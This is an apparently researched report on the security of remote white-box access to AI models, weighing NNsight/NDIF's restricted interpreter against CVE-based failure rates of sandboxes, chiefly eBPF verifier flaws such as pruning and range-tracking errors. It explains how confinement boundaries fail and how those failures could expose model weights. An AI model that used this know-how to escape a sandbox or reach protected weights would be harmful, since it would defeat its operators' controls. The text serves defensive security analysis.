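# How often restricted interpreters and verifiers fail, and what that implies for remote access to AI models

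## Running a researcher's computation on someone else's model

Remote white-box access lets a researcher study the inside of a large AI model without holding a copy of it. The researcher writes a computation, sends it to the machine where the model runs, and receives the results. The model's owner therefore runs a stranger's code close to an asset that the stranger must not take. One proposed safeguard is to accept only a limited set of operations considered too simple to do harm. Whether an owner should rely on this safeguard depends a good deal on how often similar software has failed elsewhere. Web browsers, cloud computing companies and the Linux operating system all run strangers' code every day, and their failures are on public record.

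### What researchers want and what labs fear

A language model consists mostly of its weights, billions of numbers set during training, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. The model processes a prompt through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with its own weights and passes the results to the next layer. These intermediate results, called activations, last only while the model processes that prompt, whereas the weights stay the same across prompts.

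Most commercial services offer black-box access, in which the customer sends text and gets text back. White-box access also exposes some of the model's internals, such as activations or gradients (a gradient measures how much an output would change if some internal number changed slightly). Full white-box access includes the weights, and there are several levels between black-box and full access.

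A team at Northeastern University develops the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service for this kind of research that researchers use through a Python library called NNsight. NDIF's *NNsight AI Agent Guide* shows what the extra access is for with an example of activation patching. A researcher asks a model which sport Megan Rapinoe plays and copies the sixth layer's activations at the last word of the prompt. The researcher then asks the same about Shaquille O'Neal and replaces the activations at the last word in the same layer with the copied ones. If the model now answers "soccer" for O'Neal, a basketball player, the information about the sport had already reached that point in the network. Someone with black-box access could find out that the model can name both players' sports, but not where in the network that information is. NDIF cites a survey by Casper and colleagues of the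 safety research methods that black-box access hinders.

Giving researchers the weights would let them run their computations, but the lab could not recall the copy, and anyone holding it could run it without the lab's filters, retrain it or pass it on. As an example of the danger, NDIF cites Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose open release led to a proliferation of child sexual abuse material. The *Confidential Inference Paper*, which Anthropic hosts, also lists business, security, privacy and compliance as reasons for keeping a model's computations confidential. It points out that the computation needs full access to the inputs, the outputs and the weights. A lab offering remote access therefore cannot lock the weights away while the model is running, and any other code on that machine runs near them.

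Many researchers can't run the largest models even when the weights are public, because the models are too large for their hardware. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues found in *NNsight and NDIF* (International Conference on Learning Representations, 2025) that most research on model internals uses models far less capable than the best open ones. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models at the time, has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. That is more than ten 80-gigabyte graphics processors can hold, and few university groups have that much hardware free.

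### Moving the computation to the model

Researchers can experiment on a model they do not hold in two ways. The model's host can send them the activations, or it can run their computation on the machines where the model is running.

Petals, a system that spreads a model over volunteers' computers, sends the activations at a given layer to the researcher, who edits them on their own computer and sends them back. The model then continues from that layer. This has a security advantage, because nobody else's machine runs the researcher's code, but it creates a lot of network traffic, since activations are large and every edit requires a round trip. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that Petals and NDIF were about equally fast at running a model normally, but NDIF was much faster when an experiment changed activations.

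NDIF sends a researcher's computation to a model that the service hosts. It keeps several models loaded, and its list includes versions of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Many users share each loaded model, and NDIF says their tasks may take as little as a fraction of a second. Researchers avoid the long wait for a large model to load, but they face a roughly constant communication delay. The team tested models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, or weights, and found that running remotely was faster for models with about 3 billion or more.

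The drawback is that the operator must run untrusted code, which means code from someone it does not fully trust. Most untrusted code comes from honest people, but some of them make mistakes. The operator therefore needs a sandbox, which confines the code to the resources the operator has given it. On a shared research service, the sandbox must keep users away from both the weights and each other.

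### The intervention graph

NNsight's original answer was to avoid running the researcher's program at all. Inside a block of code that names the prompt, an experiment can be as short as this:

```
hidden = model.transformer.h[5].output[0]
hidden[:, -1, :] = 0
logits = model.lm_head.output.save()
```

The first line reads the activations that leave the sixth layer (layers are numbered from zero). The second sets the activations at the last word to zero. The third gets the final scores the model uses to pick the next word and marks them for return to the researcher.

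In the 2025 paper's design, Python computed nothing when it reached these lines on the researcher's laptop. NNsight relies on "fake tensors", as the team explained in *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference*, a post on the developer forum of PyTorch, the software library in which most such models run. A tensor is an array of numbers, and a fake one has a shape but no contents. When a line uses a fake tensor, NNsight records the requested operation and its inputs. The result, which the team calls an intervention graph, is in effect a list of steps with arrows between them: take the output of layer six, select the last word, write zero there, take the final scores, save them.

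Only the graph goes to the server. As the model runs, the server carries out each step at the right point, here between the sixth and seventh layers. When the run ends, it sends back only the values that the researcher marked with "save". The server is an interpreter, meaning software that reads a description of a computation and performs it step by step. NDIF's server was a restricted interpreter because it checked requests against a whitelist of permitted operations and performed no others. The library wrapped 217 tensor operations, such as additions, multiplications and selections.

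The server also refused direct access to the model's parameters, but a researcher who wants to know what the parameters do can often test the effect of changing them without that access. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, giving y = Wx, and the researcher wants to know what would happen if W changed by D. The new output would be (W + D)x, which equals y + Dx. So the researcher reads x, multiplies it by D, and adds the product to y. The rest of the model then behaves as if the weights had changed, while the stored W stays the same for everyone else using the model.

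According to the paper, these measures "ensure complete separation of user experiments". The team calls this safe co-tenancy, meaning that several people's experiments can run on one copy of a model without interfering with each other.

The paper's comparison with Garçon, an internal research system at Anthropic that Elhage and colleagues described in 2021, shows why co-tenancy is worth the trouble. Garçon also lets researchers inspect and modify large models on remote machines, but they do so by attaching arbitrary code to the model. According to the NNsight team, this makes sharing unsafe, so each Garçon user needs a separate instance of the model. A company can bear that expense for its own staff, but a public service could not feasibly give every visitor a copy of a model that fills ten or more processors. Restricting users to simple operations therefore saves hardware as well as improving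 security. An operator who lifted the restriction would need either another way to keep users apart or much more hardware.

### The simplicity claim

In a 2025 forum discussion, a commenter who had talked to NNsight engineers wrote that working with activations takes only a small number of very simple operations. According to the commenter, the engineers saw little risk of malicious code running on the server because the operations they allow are so simple. The commenter added that accepting computations from users still opens a far larger attack surface (the sum of the places where an outsider's input reaches a system) than accepting none, and that a lab might reasonably decide the benefit does not justify it.

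The engineers' view is second-hand, from an informal exchange, and is not a security analysis. But it makes explicit an argument that the paper leaves mostly implicit. This argument, which we call the simplicity claim, is that a system is safe because the operations it permits are few and simple.

A language that can add, multiply and select from arrays has no instruction for opening a file or contacting another computer. An engineer can also review its 217 operations one at a time, whereas no one can review every program that could be written in Python.

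But an operation that is simple to state can need complicated code. Code that adds two arrays, for example, must handle different shapes and number formats and find the right memory on the right processor. The sandbox holds only if that code has no boundary failures, meaning flaws that would let confined code read, write or run something outside the sandbox. A flaw that only crashes the server does not count. Fewer and simpler operations probably mean fewer boundary failures, but an owner deciding whether to admit outside researchers needs to know how many remain.

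The stakes for NDIF itself are moderate. The models it hosts are open, so anyone can download the weights, and the sandbox mainly protects one researcher's work from another's. But the paper also encourages companies with secret models to adopt the approach. It describes the lack of access to proprietary models as a key limitation, says the system was designed with the secrecy of parameters in mind, and says companies could feasibly support it on those terms. If a company did, a single boundary failure might expose the weights it meant to keep secret.

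### From a graph to ordinary Python

NNsight has since moved away from the design on which the simplicity claim rests. According to NDIF's guide to version 0.5 and later, the library captures the text of the researcher's block, compiles it, and runs it in its own thread alongside the model. When the code requests an activation that the model has not yet computed, the thread pauses until the value arrives. The values are now real tensors instead of fake ones, and NDIF describes this as "real PyTorch code executing in a thread".

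The change makes NNsight easier for researchers to use. Before version 0.5, a researcher who wanted to zero a layer only if its activations exceeded some threshold had to express the condition with a special NNsight function, and repetition required another. Researchers can now use Python's ordinary "if" and "for". Release notes from NDIF (2026) show that version 0.5.6 was out by the end of September 2025 and version 0.5.15 in mid-January 2026, so the engineers' reported confidence in simple operations dates from within about a year of the move to ordinary Python.

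For remote work, the library sends the researcher's code to the server, and the form of that code has also changed. Until January 2026, the 0.5 releases sent bytecode, the lower-level instructions into which Python translates a program before running it. Fiotto-Kaufman (2026), in a set of changes for version 0.5.16, replaced the bytecode with source code, the text as the researcher wrote it. According to an automated review of the changes, this was done for compatibility, so that a researcher with Python 3.10 can send work to a server that uses Python 3.11. The same changes let researchers send their own Python modules, which are bundles of code that other programs can import.

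Later releases of NDIF's *nnsight* take the same approach. On the package page for version 0.6.2, the developers tell users that their code "runs directly". On the page for version 0.8.4, dated 23 November 2026, they invite users to write "ordinary Python" and run the same block on a laptop or, by adding one setting, on NDIF.

NDIF still has a whitelist of some kind. In January 2026, the contents list of its technical documentation included a section called "Python Module Whitelist" in the chapter on remote execution. Judging by the name, it governs which modules a researcher's code may use on the server. That would be a different sort of limit from the paper's whitelist of operations, which spells out everything a computation can do and whose length is a fair measure of how much there is to check. A module whitelist limits what a program can draw on, but the program is still in a general-purpose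 language, with loops, conditions and functions its author wrote.

The user documentation does not explain how the server now keeps users separate. The guide describes a remote request from checking the researcher's key, through queueing and running the job, to downloading the results, but it mentions neither a whitelist nor any isolation between users. The package pages for versions 0.6.2 and 0.8.4 do not mention them either. Operators have little reason to put such details into instructions for researchers, so the omission does not suggest that the server lacks protections. However, the paper's argument for safe co-tenancy was based on graphs and permitted operations, and it cannot be assumed to apply to the service as it runs today.

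The simplicity claim is still relevant because a lab could build a service on the older, narrower design, which the NNsight paper recommends to companies. A lab might also start with a narrow language and expand it later because its researchers keep asking for loops.

### Four technologies with a longer record

Remote access to the internals of AI models is too recent to have a meaningful failure rate. Other services that run user-submitted computations, such as PySyft, provide some further evidence, but the long records come from four technologies outside AI that have confined untrusted code on a large scale for years.

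eBPF is a facility that loads small programs into the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, after a verifier has examined each program and rejected it unless it can show that the program obeys the rules. The JIT (just-in-time) compiler in a web browser turns the JavaScript of a web page into machine code while the page runs, and has to do so without giving the page the run of the computer. WebAssembly runtimes execute programs in a compact instruction format whose designers had confinement in mind from the beginning. Hypervisors run several virtual machines on one computer and keep them apart, which allows a cloud company to rent the same server to customers who have never heard of each other.

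Operators of eBPF, WebAssembly, JavaScript engines and hypervisors are in much the same position as NDIF. They run someone else's code on a machine that holds things the code must not touch, and speed or cost rules out giving each user separate hardware. The four systems differ in how much they permit, which makes them useful for testing the simplicity claim. eBPF and WebAssembly, with their small instruction sets, are the most similar to the intervention graph. A JavaScript engine accepts a full programming language, as NNsight now does. A hypervisor lets the guest run almost any machine code and confines it by allowing only a few channels to the outside world.

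The developers of all four also publish many of the flaws they fix, often as CVEs, which are entries in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. We can use these records to estimate how often boundary failures have been found in systems of this general kind. This base rate is a starting point for judging a new system.

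## How a vulnerability record becomes a failure rate

The base rate is the number of failures in these records divided by some measure of exposure, such as years of use. Deciding which flaws to count is harder than doing the division, because the public catalogues list flaws that could let an attacker take control of a machine alongside flaws that only cause a spurious warning.

### From a bug to a loss

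People use "security failure" for at least five different events.

| Event | What has happened | Where it may become public |
|---|---|---|
| Bug | The software does something its developers did not intend | Bug trackers, records of code changes |
| Boundary failure | A bug would let confined code reach outside its sandbox | Security advisories, CVE entries |
| Demonstrated exploit | Researchers have written code that does cross the boundary | Papers, talks, reward programmes |
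| Use by attackers | Someone has used the flaw on a real system without permission | Incident reports, lists of exploited flaws |
| Loss | The attacker has taken or damaged something of value | Company statements, court records, often nowhere |

Boundary failures are probably the best event to count. They are common enough to give a rate, and a lab with valuable weights has to assume that a capable attacker would try to turn one into a theft. A lab cares most about losses, but they make a poor basis for a rate because they are rare, a victim may not notice that someone has copied a file, and victims who do notice often keep quiet. Bugs are plentiful, but most have nothing to do with the sandbox. The rate of boundary failures will overstate how often thefts happen, and it is hard to say by how much.

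Alsawaf (2026) used a series of language models to sort all 481 Linux kernel CVEs published since the start of July 2026, and reported the results in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, a message to a security mailing list. None called for an emergency update on ordinary systems, but the models flagged nine, or about 2%, as serious for particular setups. Two of the nine were in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, and both could give an attacker full control of the host computer. Only one of the two could be reached from a virtual machine. The other required a program already running on the host, so a count of virtual machine escapes should leave it out.

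Nine is also not the right number of boundary failures. The aim was to decide what to patch urgently, so the models set aside some real flaws because a fix was already out, including another KVM flaw that could give an attacker more control. A base rate should include such flaws. Chandramouli, Singhal and colleagues (2019), at the US standards institute NIST, took an approach better suited to counting. They sorted the recorded flaws of two hypervisors by the function that failed, the type of attack and where the attack came from.

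A flaw's place in the table can also change years later. Corbet (2019), in *What to do about CVE numbers*, reported a talk in which Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, described fixing a bug in his own code. Nobody realized for three years that the fix had closed a serious vulnerability.

### CVE entries, severity scores and lists of exploited flaws

The CVE programme began in 1999, and the MITRE Corporation maintains it. Each entry gives a flaw a unique number and a short description, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Organisations called CVE numbering authorities assign the numbers, mostly for their own products. An entry does not mean that anyone has exploited the flaw or could exploit it.

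Many entries also carry a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3.1, the scorer makes eight judgements. Four cover how the attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is, what privileges it needs, and whether a user has to help. Three cover the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The last, "scope", is whether the damage spreads beyond the part of the system responsible for the flawed component. Scope is the closest of the eight to a boundary failure.

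Scorers disagree about scope, meaning whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for kernel.org as of 04/25/2026* (2026) compares scores from the kernel project with those from NIST, which runs the database. For one flaw, the kernel project judged that the damage would spread and that the attack was difficult, and NIST disagreed on both points. Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*, found scores for only 58% of 6,464 kernel CVEs, and the scores had almost no relation to how quickly developers fixed the flaws. They also point out that the current CVSS standard treats the score as a measure of severity, which users must combine with facts about their own systems to judge their risk. Filtering a catalogue by score therefore can't replace reading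 the entries.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency maintains the best-known record of flaws that attackers have used, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. It includes a flaw only if there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it, so it gives a good lower limit on the number of exploited flaws but misses attacks that nobody noticed. Flaws in a hosted service that only the operator can repair often never get a CVE, and this could easily be true of flaws in a small research service for AI models.

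### From a count to a probability

Suppose a system has had N boundary failures in T years. The estimated rate, usually written λ (lambda), is

λ = N/T

and the chance of at least one more in the next t years is

1 − exp(−λt)

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. To see where this comes from, cut the t years into n short intervals. If failures arrive independently and at a steady rate, each interval has a chance of about λt/n of containing one. The chance that every interval is free of failures is (1 − λt/n) multiplied by itself n times, which approaches exp(−λt) as the intervals get shorter. Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of at least one failure.

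A hypothetical sandbox with three boundary failures in four years has a failure rate of 3/4, or 0.75 a year. The chance of at least one failure in the next year is 1 − exp(−0.75), or about 53%, and over three years it is about 89%.

Three failures are not much evidence, though. The standard 95% interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, which over four years gives a rate of 0.15 to 2.2 a year and a 14% to 89% chance of at least one failure in the next year. Pooling similar systems narrows the range, but it assumes that the systems really are alike. N is then the total number of failures and T the total years of use across the systems, so five systems used for four years each give 20 system-years.

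A system with no recorded failures has an estimated failure rate of zero, which is not credible. The usual remedy is to calculate how high the true rate λ could be before a record with no failures became unlikely. If we set the threshold at a 5% chance, we solve exp(−λT) = 0.05, where T is the length of the record. The solution is almost exactly λ = 3/T, which statisticians call the rule of three.

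After five years without a failure, the upper limit is 3/5, or 0.6 failures a year, which still allows a 45% chance of a failure in the next year. A clean record alone would have to last nearly 60 years to bring that chance below 5%. After four clean years, the upper limit is 0.75 a year, the same as the estimated rate for the sandbox that failed three times. A clean record therefore can't justify much confidence in a new system, because the record is too short.

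The rule also assumes that someone would have found and published any failure. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares five products that confine code written by AI. One of them is built on libkrun, which had no published CVEs, but also no academic study and no fuzzing by its developers (fuzzing is automated testing with huge numbers of random or altered inputs). The paper leaves libkrun out of its ranking of CVE histories, calling its empty record "absence-of-signal, not safety". For a system like that, T should include only the years in which competent people were looking for failures, which may be close to none.

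The result is the chance that people will *find* at least one boundary failure in the period, not the chance that an attacker will steal something. It doesn't grow with the number of machines, because every copy of a program has the same flaw.

### How the Linux kernel's count rose about fortyfold

The formula requires a count that means the same thing every year, but the meaning of the Linux kernel's count has changed, for a reason that has little to do with the kernel's code.

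Before 2024, other organisations decided which kernel flaws received CVEs. Corbet reports a total of 1,005 for 2006 to 2018, or roughly 80 a year. Developers had already fixed 414 of these flaws when someone requested a CVE. According to Greg KH, many of those requests came from engineers who needed a CVE to get a worthwhile fix into their company's product. He also said only a small portion of the kernel's security fixes received a CVE, so the old count was too low.

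In February 2024, the Linux kernel project became the authority that assigns CVE numbers for its own code. The kernel documentation's *CVEs* page says the team is "overly cautious" and assigns numbers freely because almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, and this is often not evident when developers fix it. Jones (2024), a member of the team, described the procedure in *How kernel CVE numbers are assigned*. Three people read every change to the stable versions of the kernel and voted on it. A change with three votes received a CVE, and one with two votes was reviewed again. Over two release series, they gave CVEs to 863 of 16,514 changes, about 5%. Jones looks for memory errors and data leaks, but also for crashes and lock-ups, which are not boundary failures. The team does not try to separate severe flaws from mild ones because it can't know how each user has set up the kernel.

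| Period | Kernel CVEs | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2018 | about 80 a year | CVEs from other organisations |
| February–May 2024 | 19 a day | CVEs by date of issue, including some for older fixes |
| 2024 | 3,069 | Fixes made that year |
| 2025 | 2,421 | Fixes made that year |
| January–November 2026 | 8,283 | Fixes made in those months |

The daily figure comes from *Patch Me If You Can* (Kudrjavets, 2025), the 2024 and 2025 figures from a post by gregkh marking the team's 10,000th CVE, and the last from *Security Fix Dynamics* (Beale, 2026). The annual count rose nearly fortyfold, from about 80 to about 3,000, but the kernel did not become forty times less secure in the spring of 2024. Critics said the new numbers were mostly noise. A post by dangoodin quotes a newsletter's complaint that the team had issued over 1,100 CVEs in May and that the vast majority of its CVEs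 were for trivial bug fixes.

The new policy also raised the counts for earlier years, because the team assigned CVEs to old fixes. In May 2024, a table in *Re: CVEs issued by the Linux kernel CNA* (Greg KH, 2024) showed 43 CVEs for 2022. By the time of the 10,000th CVE, less than two years later, the figure for 2022 was 2,041. A failure rate for 2022 calculated from the later figure would be about 47 times the rate calculated from the earlier one.

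An average that covers years before and after the change is hard to interpret. *Analysis of the eBPF Vulnerabilities in the Linux Kernel* (Rizza, Sisto and Valenza, 2026) covers 249 CVE records from 2014 to April 2025, or about 22 a year, but most of those years fall under the old practice and the last one under the new. As a count of boundary failures, the number of records before 2024 is probably too low and the number since then is certainly too high, so someone has to classify the entries one by one.

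### Other things that distort a count

The formula assumes that failures arrive independently, but disclosures often come in batches. In *432 Linux kernel CVEs*, Schaumann (2026) counted 432 CVEs in about 31 hours in July 2026. Greg KH (2026), in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, replied that he had fallen behind on reviewing them after six weeks of conferences and holidays. Counting flaws by the date of the fix removes batches caused by review delays, but not the real clusters that form when one discovery sends other researchers to the same code. Beale found clustering when studying how often kernel fixes themselves need fixing. For fixes longer than 80 lines, the assumption of independence predicted that 30% would need at least one later repair, but only 21% did, because the repairs were concentrated on fewer fixes. When failures cluster, the formula overstates the chance of having any failure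 in a year and understates how many failures a bad year can bring.

Developers sometimes fix a security flaw without saying so, either because they have not recognised it or because they don't want to alert attackers, so the record shows too few flaws. According to *Linux*, heise's account of the 2024 change, kernel developers hid CVE numbers or removed them from descriptions of their changes for decades. *Learning to Catch Security Patches* (2020) searched the descriptions of known security fixes for words related to security. About 37% of those for Linux had none, as did as many as 99% of those for the encryption library OpenSSL. An earlier study, *Security impact ratings considered harmful* (2009), looked for serious flaws behind public fixes with no known security consequences. It found one that could give an attacker administrator control and had been public for more than ten months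 without a CVE.

Other entries are duplicates, or describe no flaw at all. Corbet's report mentions one kernel fix with three CVE numbers, and one CVE, for the processor flaw Spectre version 1, with over 100 fixes. The number of entries depends partly on how someone divided up the problem. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* (2019) calls this abstraction bias, a term from Christey and Martin, who maintained two vulnerability catalogues. Some researchers also seek CVEs to improve their résumés. One such entry, in 2019, described a kernel memory leak that did not exist. NVD gave it a medium score, and the "fix" introduced a real leak, which some Linux distributions shipped because their rules required a fix for every CVE. *A Survey on Vulnerability Prioritization* (2025) also warns that people over-report critical flaws to attract attention or funding. The kernel team had withdrawn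 254 of its first 10,000 CVEs. That share is small, but it includes only entries that someone challenged.

A failure rate depends on the denominator as much as on the count of vulnerabilities. Dividing by years suits an operator who wants to know what to expect next year. Dividing by lines of code helps compare a large system with a small one if flaws are roughly proportional to size, but many of those lines may not be in use. Greg KH estimates that only about 10% of kernel CVEs concern files that a "normal" system uses. Dividing by users makes popular software look safe, even though one flaw exposes all of its users.

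Failures per hour of expert effort would be the most informative rate for an owner who expects a determined attacker. Suppose two sandboxes have each had three boundary failures in four years, but experts spent 20,000 hours attacking one and 200 hours attacking the other. Their yearly rates are the same, but the first failed about once every 6,700 hours of attack and the second about once every 67. Almost nobody publishes these hours, so in practice one has to use years and adjust roughly for effort.

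### Weakness, scrutiny and reward programmes

A disclosed flaw is evidence that the software was weak at that point. It is also evidence that somebody competent was looking and that the developers were willing to publish. Roughly,

recorded failures = failures present × share found × share published

Two systems can have the same number of recorded failures but very different numbers still undiscovered. Suppose one system contains 100 boundary failures, of which researchers find a tenth, and another contains 20, of which they find half. If the developers publish and fix everything the researchers find, both records list 10 failures, but 90 remain in the first system and 10 in the second.

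Two of these factors have changed for the kernel. The share published rose in 2024 because the policy changed, and the share found rose in 2026 as AI tools came into wide use. Beale notes that code written years ago cannot have got worse in the meantime. Comparisons between vendors have the same problem. Linuxiac's *Linux Tops 2026 CVE Charts, Greg KH Says That's a Good Thing* (2026) reports 2,308 CVEs for Linux and 843 for Microsoft in the first half of 2026, and Greg KH attributes the difference to responsible reporting. He has an interest in that explanation, but the general point is sound. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), a study of flaws in encryption software, does not use the number of known CVEs as an absolute measure because it may reflect a vendor's policy better than a system's security.

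A reward programme with fixed rules avoids some of this. The organiser names a target, defines success (for example, reading a secret file from inside the sandbox) and pays anyone who achieves it. Each payment then represents a demonstrated exploit, so crashes, duplicates and theoretical flaws aren't counted. The definition of success also stays the same, so a programme that paid only for working escapes from a Linux sandbox would have had no reason to record a fortyfold jump when the kernel project changed its CVE policy. The money also gives people a reason to look for exploits, which makes a period without claims stronger evidence of security than an empty CVE list.

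How meaningful an unclaimed prize is depends on the size of the reward and on who tried to win it. A skilled researcher may not spend three months on a prize worth two weeks' pay, and someone who finds an escape might sell it elsewhere for more. Organisers also change the prizes and the targets, and a rate that spans such a change has the same defect as a kernel vulnerability count that spans 2024. They seldom publish the number of serious attempts, which one would need to turn an unclaimed prize into an upper limit on the failure rate.

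## eBPF: a verifier inside the Linux kernel

eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter) lets people add small programs to the Linux kernel without changing the kernel's own code. The original packet filter only selected network traffic. Engineers now also use eBPF to direct traffic, find out why a server is slow and enforce security rules. These jobs run faster inside the kernel because the computer doesn't have to keep switching between the kernel and ordinary programs.

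The kernel controls all of a machine's memory, so a malicious program inside it could read or change anything. Linux relies on a verifier to prevent this. Developers have been improving the verifier since 2014, so its record is a long test of the simplicity claim.

### How a program gets into the kernel

A developer usually writes an eBPF program in C or Rust, and a compiler turns it into bytecode, a list of basic instructions such as "add", "compare" and "read from memory". An application then submits the bytecode to the kernel. The kernel's verifier checks that every instruction is valid and reachable, that the program will end, and that it uses only the memory it is allowed to access, as Sisto (2025) explains in *On the security of eBPF Linux kernel extensions*. If the program passes, a JIT compiler translates it into machine code. The kernel then runs that code with kernel privileges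 whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a packet arriving.

eBPF programs do much of their work by calling helper functions, which are ready-made pieces of kernel code. Sisto counts more than 200 of them. Programs also store data in "maps", which ordinary applications can read and write too. Huang, Sampson and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a systematic analysis of eBPF's memory safety, point out that the helpers do not check for themselves that a program is using them safely. If the verifier wrongly accepts a program, no later check on its memory use will stop it.

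The verifier's central technique is range tracking. At each point in the program, it records the smallest and largest values that each number could have. Suppose a program uses a byte from a network packet as the index i into an array of eight entries, numbered 0 to 7.

| Step in the program | Possible values of i |
|---|---|
| Set i to a byte from the packet | 0 to 255 |
| Keep only the last three bits of i | 0 to 7 |
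| Read entry i of the array | 0 to 7, all valid |

The verifier accepts this program because no packet could make it read outside the array. If the program added 1 to i before reading the array, i could range from 1 to 8, and the verifier would reject the program because the array has no entry 8.

The recorded range can safely be too wide, though the verifier may then reject a harmless program. If the range is too narrow, the verifier may accept a dangerous one. A method that never makes the range too narrow is called sound.

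The verifier also has to follow both sides of each branch in a program. Twenty branches in a row can create over a million paths, so the verifier saves time by pruning. Suppose it has found that the program is safe from a certain point onward for values of i from 0 to 7. If another path reaches that point with i between 2 and 5, the verifier can skip the rest of that path. Pruning is sound only if the verifier compares everything that could affect safety.

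### How the verifier has failed

CVE-2023-2163 was an error in pruning. The verifier leaves some values out of its comparisons because they can't affect safety. According to Huang and colleagues, the verifier failed to record that one value depended on another, so it ignored a value that did matter and skipped a path it should have examined. On that path, a number the verifier had recorded as zero could be large, which let a program reach memory outside its limits. Sisto lists the flaw as present from Linux 5.3, released in 2019, until the 2023 fixes.

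CVE-2022-23222 came from a new feature. Some helpers return a memory address if they succeed and zero if they fail, and a program must check which it received before doing arithmetic on the result. The verifier enforced this rule using a list of the address types that needed the check. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) describes how Linux 5.8 introduced new types but left one of them off the list. A program could then make the verifier's record of a value differ from the real value, and use the difference to read and write kernel memory. Similar omissions could happen in any restricted language that keeps growing, because its developers must remember every existing check that a new feature affects.

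In CVE-2021-4204, the verifier did not check that the address a program passed to certain helper functions was still inside the memory the program had reserved, so those functions could corrupt memory beyond it.

Huang and colleagues examined 85 automated bug reports and 17 CVEs from 2024, and sorted the verifier's weaknesses into three groups. Some checks are unsound, as in the pruning flaw, and others are missing, as in CVE-2021-4204. The third group is flaws in eBPF's kernel code, which the verifier never examines because it checks only the submitted bytecode. In Sisto's example, CVE-2024-56614, the kernel function that deletes an entry from one kind of map mishandled very large numbers and could corrupt memory outside the map, which even a perfect verifier would not have prevented.

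Huang and colleagues put the verifier at more than 22,000 lines of code in Linux 6.11, about 11 times its original size. Support for one new kind of loop, added in 2023, took 595 lines. Checking in advance that an eBPF program is safe is complicated, even though eBPF's instructions are still simple.

### What the counts show

Rizza and colleagues studied 249 eBPF-related CVEs, using each record's weakness type, severity score, affected kernel versions and dates to work out where the flaws were, what caused them and how long they lasted. Sisto, a co-author, reported an average severity of 6.3 out of 10, a median of 5.5 and a maximum of 8.8. The average delay before a fix was 1,038 days and the median was 737, with no correlation between delay and severity.

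eBPF has a reputation for fast fixes, so most of each delay probably came before anyone noticed the flaw. Fast fixes do not help much during those years, because an attacker who finds the flaw first can use it until someone else finds it too.

Other studies differ on whether most of the flaws are in the verifier. *Unleashing Unprivileged eBPF Potential with Dynamic Sandboxing* (2023) counted 56 eBPF-related CVEs from 2010 to 2023 and found that most were in the verifier. Chen and colleagues collected 2,766 eBPF defects from 2016 to 2025 and found that most were outside it.

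| Part of eBPF | Defects, 2016–2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime (helpers, maps and other code that running programs use) | 1,851 | 67% |
| Verifier | 520 | 19% |
| JIT compiler | 222 | 8% |
| Tools outside the kernel | 172 | 6% |

The studies counted different things. About 88% of the defects in the larger collection come from records of code changes, and only 7% from CVEs. Many of the defects are crashes, timing errors or failures to release memory, so the total is far above the number of boundary failures. Verifier flaws are more obviously security problems, which probably made them more likely to receive a CVE when CVEs were assigned more selectively.

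The 2023 count is probably the better basis for a rough rate of verifier flaws, because it predates the kernel project's decision to assign CVEs freely. A majority of 56 is at least 29 verifier flaws, or about three a year since the verifier first appeared in Linux at the end of 2014. That rate would give a 95% chance of at least one in any year. Not all of these flaws were boundary failures, and one early flaw only let attackers disrupt the system. But the old practice for assigning CVEs also missed many real flaws.

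Later counts are higher. Huang and colleagues report 46 verifier CVEs for 2024 alone. In February of that year, the kernel maintainers' policy changed to assign CVEs more readily. Huang and colleagues instead describe the maintainers as reluctant to assign them by then, which would make 46 look worse than it is.

They also cite 325 memory errors in eBPF found by Syzbot, Google's automated testing system for the kernel, all involving programs that the verifier had accepted. More than half dated from 2023 or later, and 45 still had no fix. However, an automated report usually shows that a program can crash the kernel or misuse memory, and finding out whether an attacker could cross the boundary takes further work.

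### Flaws disclosed in 2026

Developers were still finding the same kinds of error in 2026. BellSoft's *CVE-2026-72111* (2026) describes a bug that could make the verifier's range of possible values for a number too narrow. The verifier should have replaced an old range with a new one, but it kept only the values that appeared in both. It could therefore treat the number as having one known value when the actual value was different.

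Two flaws published in May affected pruning. In OSV's *CVE-2026-43009*, the verifier did not account for one type of instruction that both reads and writes a value, so it could treat two different situations as equivalent. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-43030 (GCVE-0-2026-43030)* (2026) describes an incorrect comparison of packet addresses that could leave a path unexplored. In August, OSV's *CVE-2026-72426* (2026) reported that the verifier could lose information about a stored address when cleaning up its records. That flaw's severity score of 8.4 is based on an attacker needing no special privileges, although most Linux systems no longer let ordinary users load eBPF programs.

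vuln.today's *Ebpf*, a page that collects vulnerability records, lists nine eBPF flaws in the Linux kernel from ten days in September 2026. Five were in the verifier: one involved pruning, two involved the type of an address, one involved a size that the verifier recorded incorrectly, and one involved a comparison that it misread. The site found no public exploit code for any of the nine. Five verifier flaws in ten days is far more than three a year, but the newer CVE policy and better tools probably explain much of the difference.

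The clearest boundary failure of the year involved both the verifier and a JIT compiler. Kim (2026), in *bpf, s390*, reported that an ordinary user could read and write kernel memory and take full control of a machine with an s390x processor, the type used in IBM mainframes. When developers replaced part of the verifier, they removed information that the s390x JIT compiler needed to clear unused parts of some numbers. A number in the compiled program could then have a different value from the one the verifier had checked. The change first appeared in a test release of Linux 6.18 and was still in the latest code when Kim reported the flaw in July 2026. Kim used AI to help find and analyse the flaw, and demonstrated the attack on a test system that allowed ordinary users to load eBPF programs.

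### Audits, fuzzers and rewards

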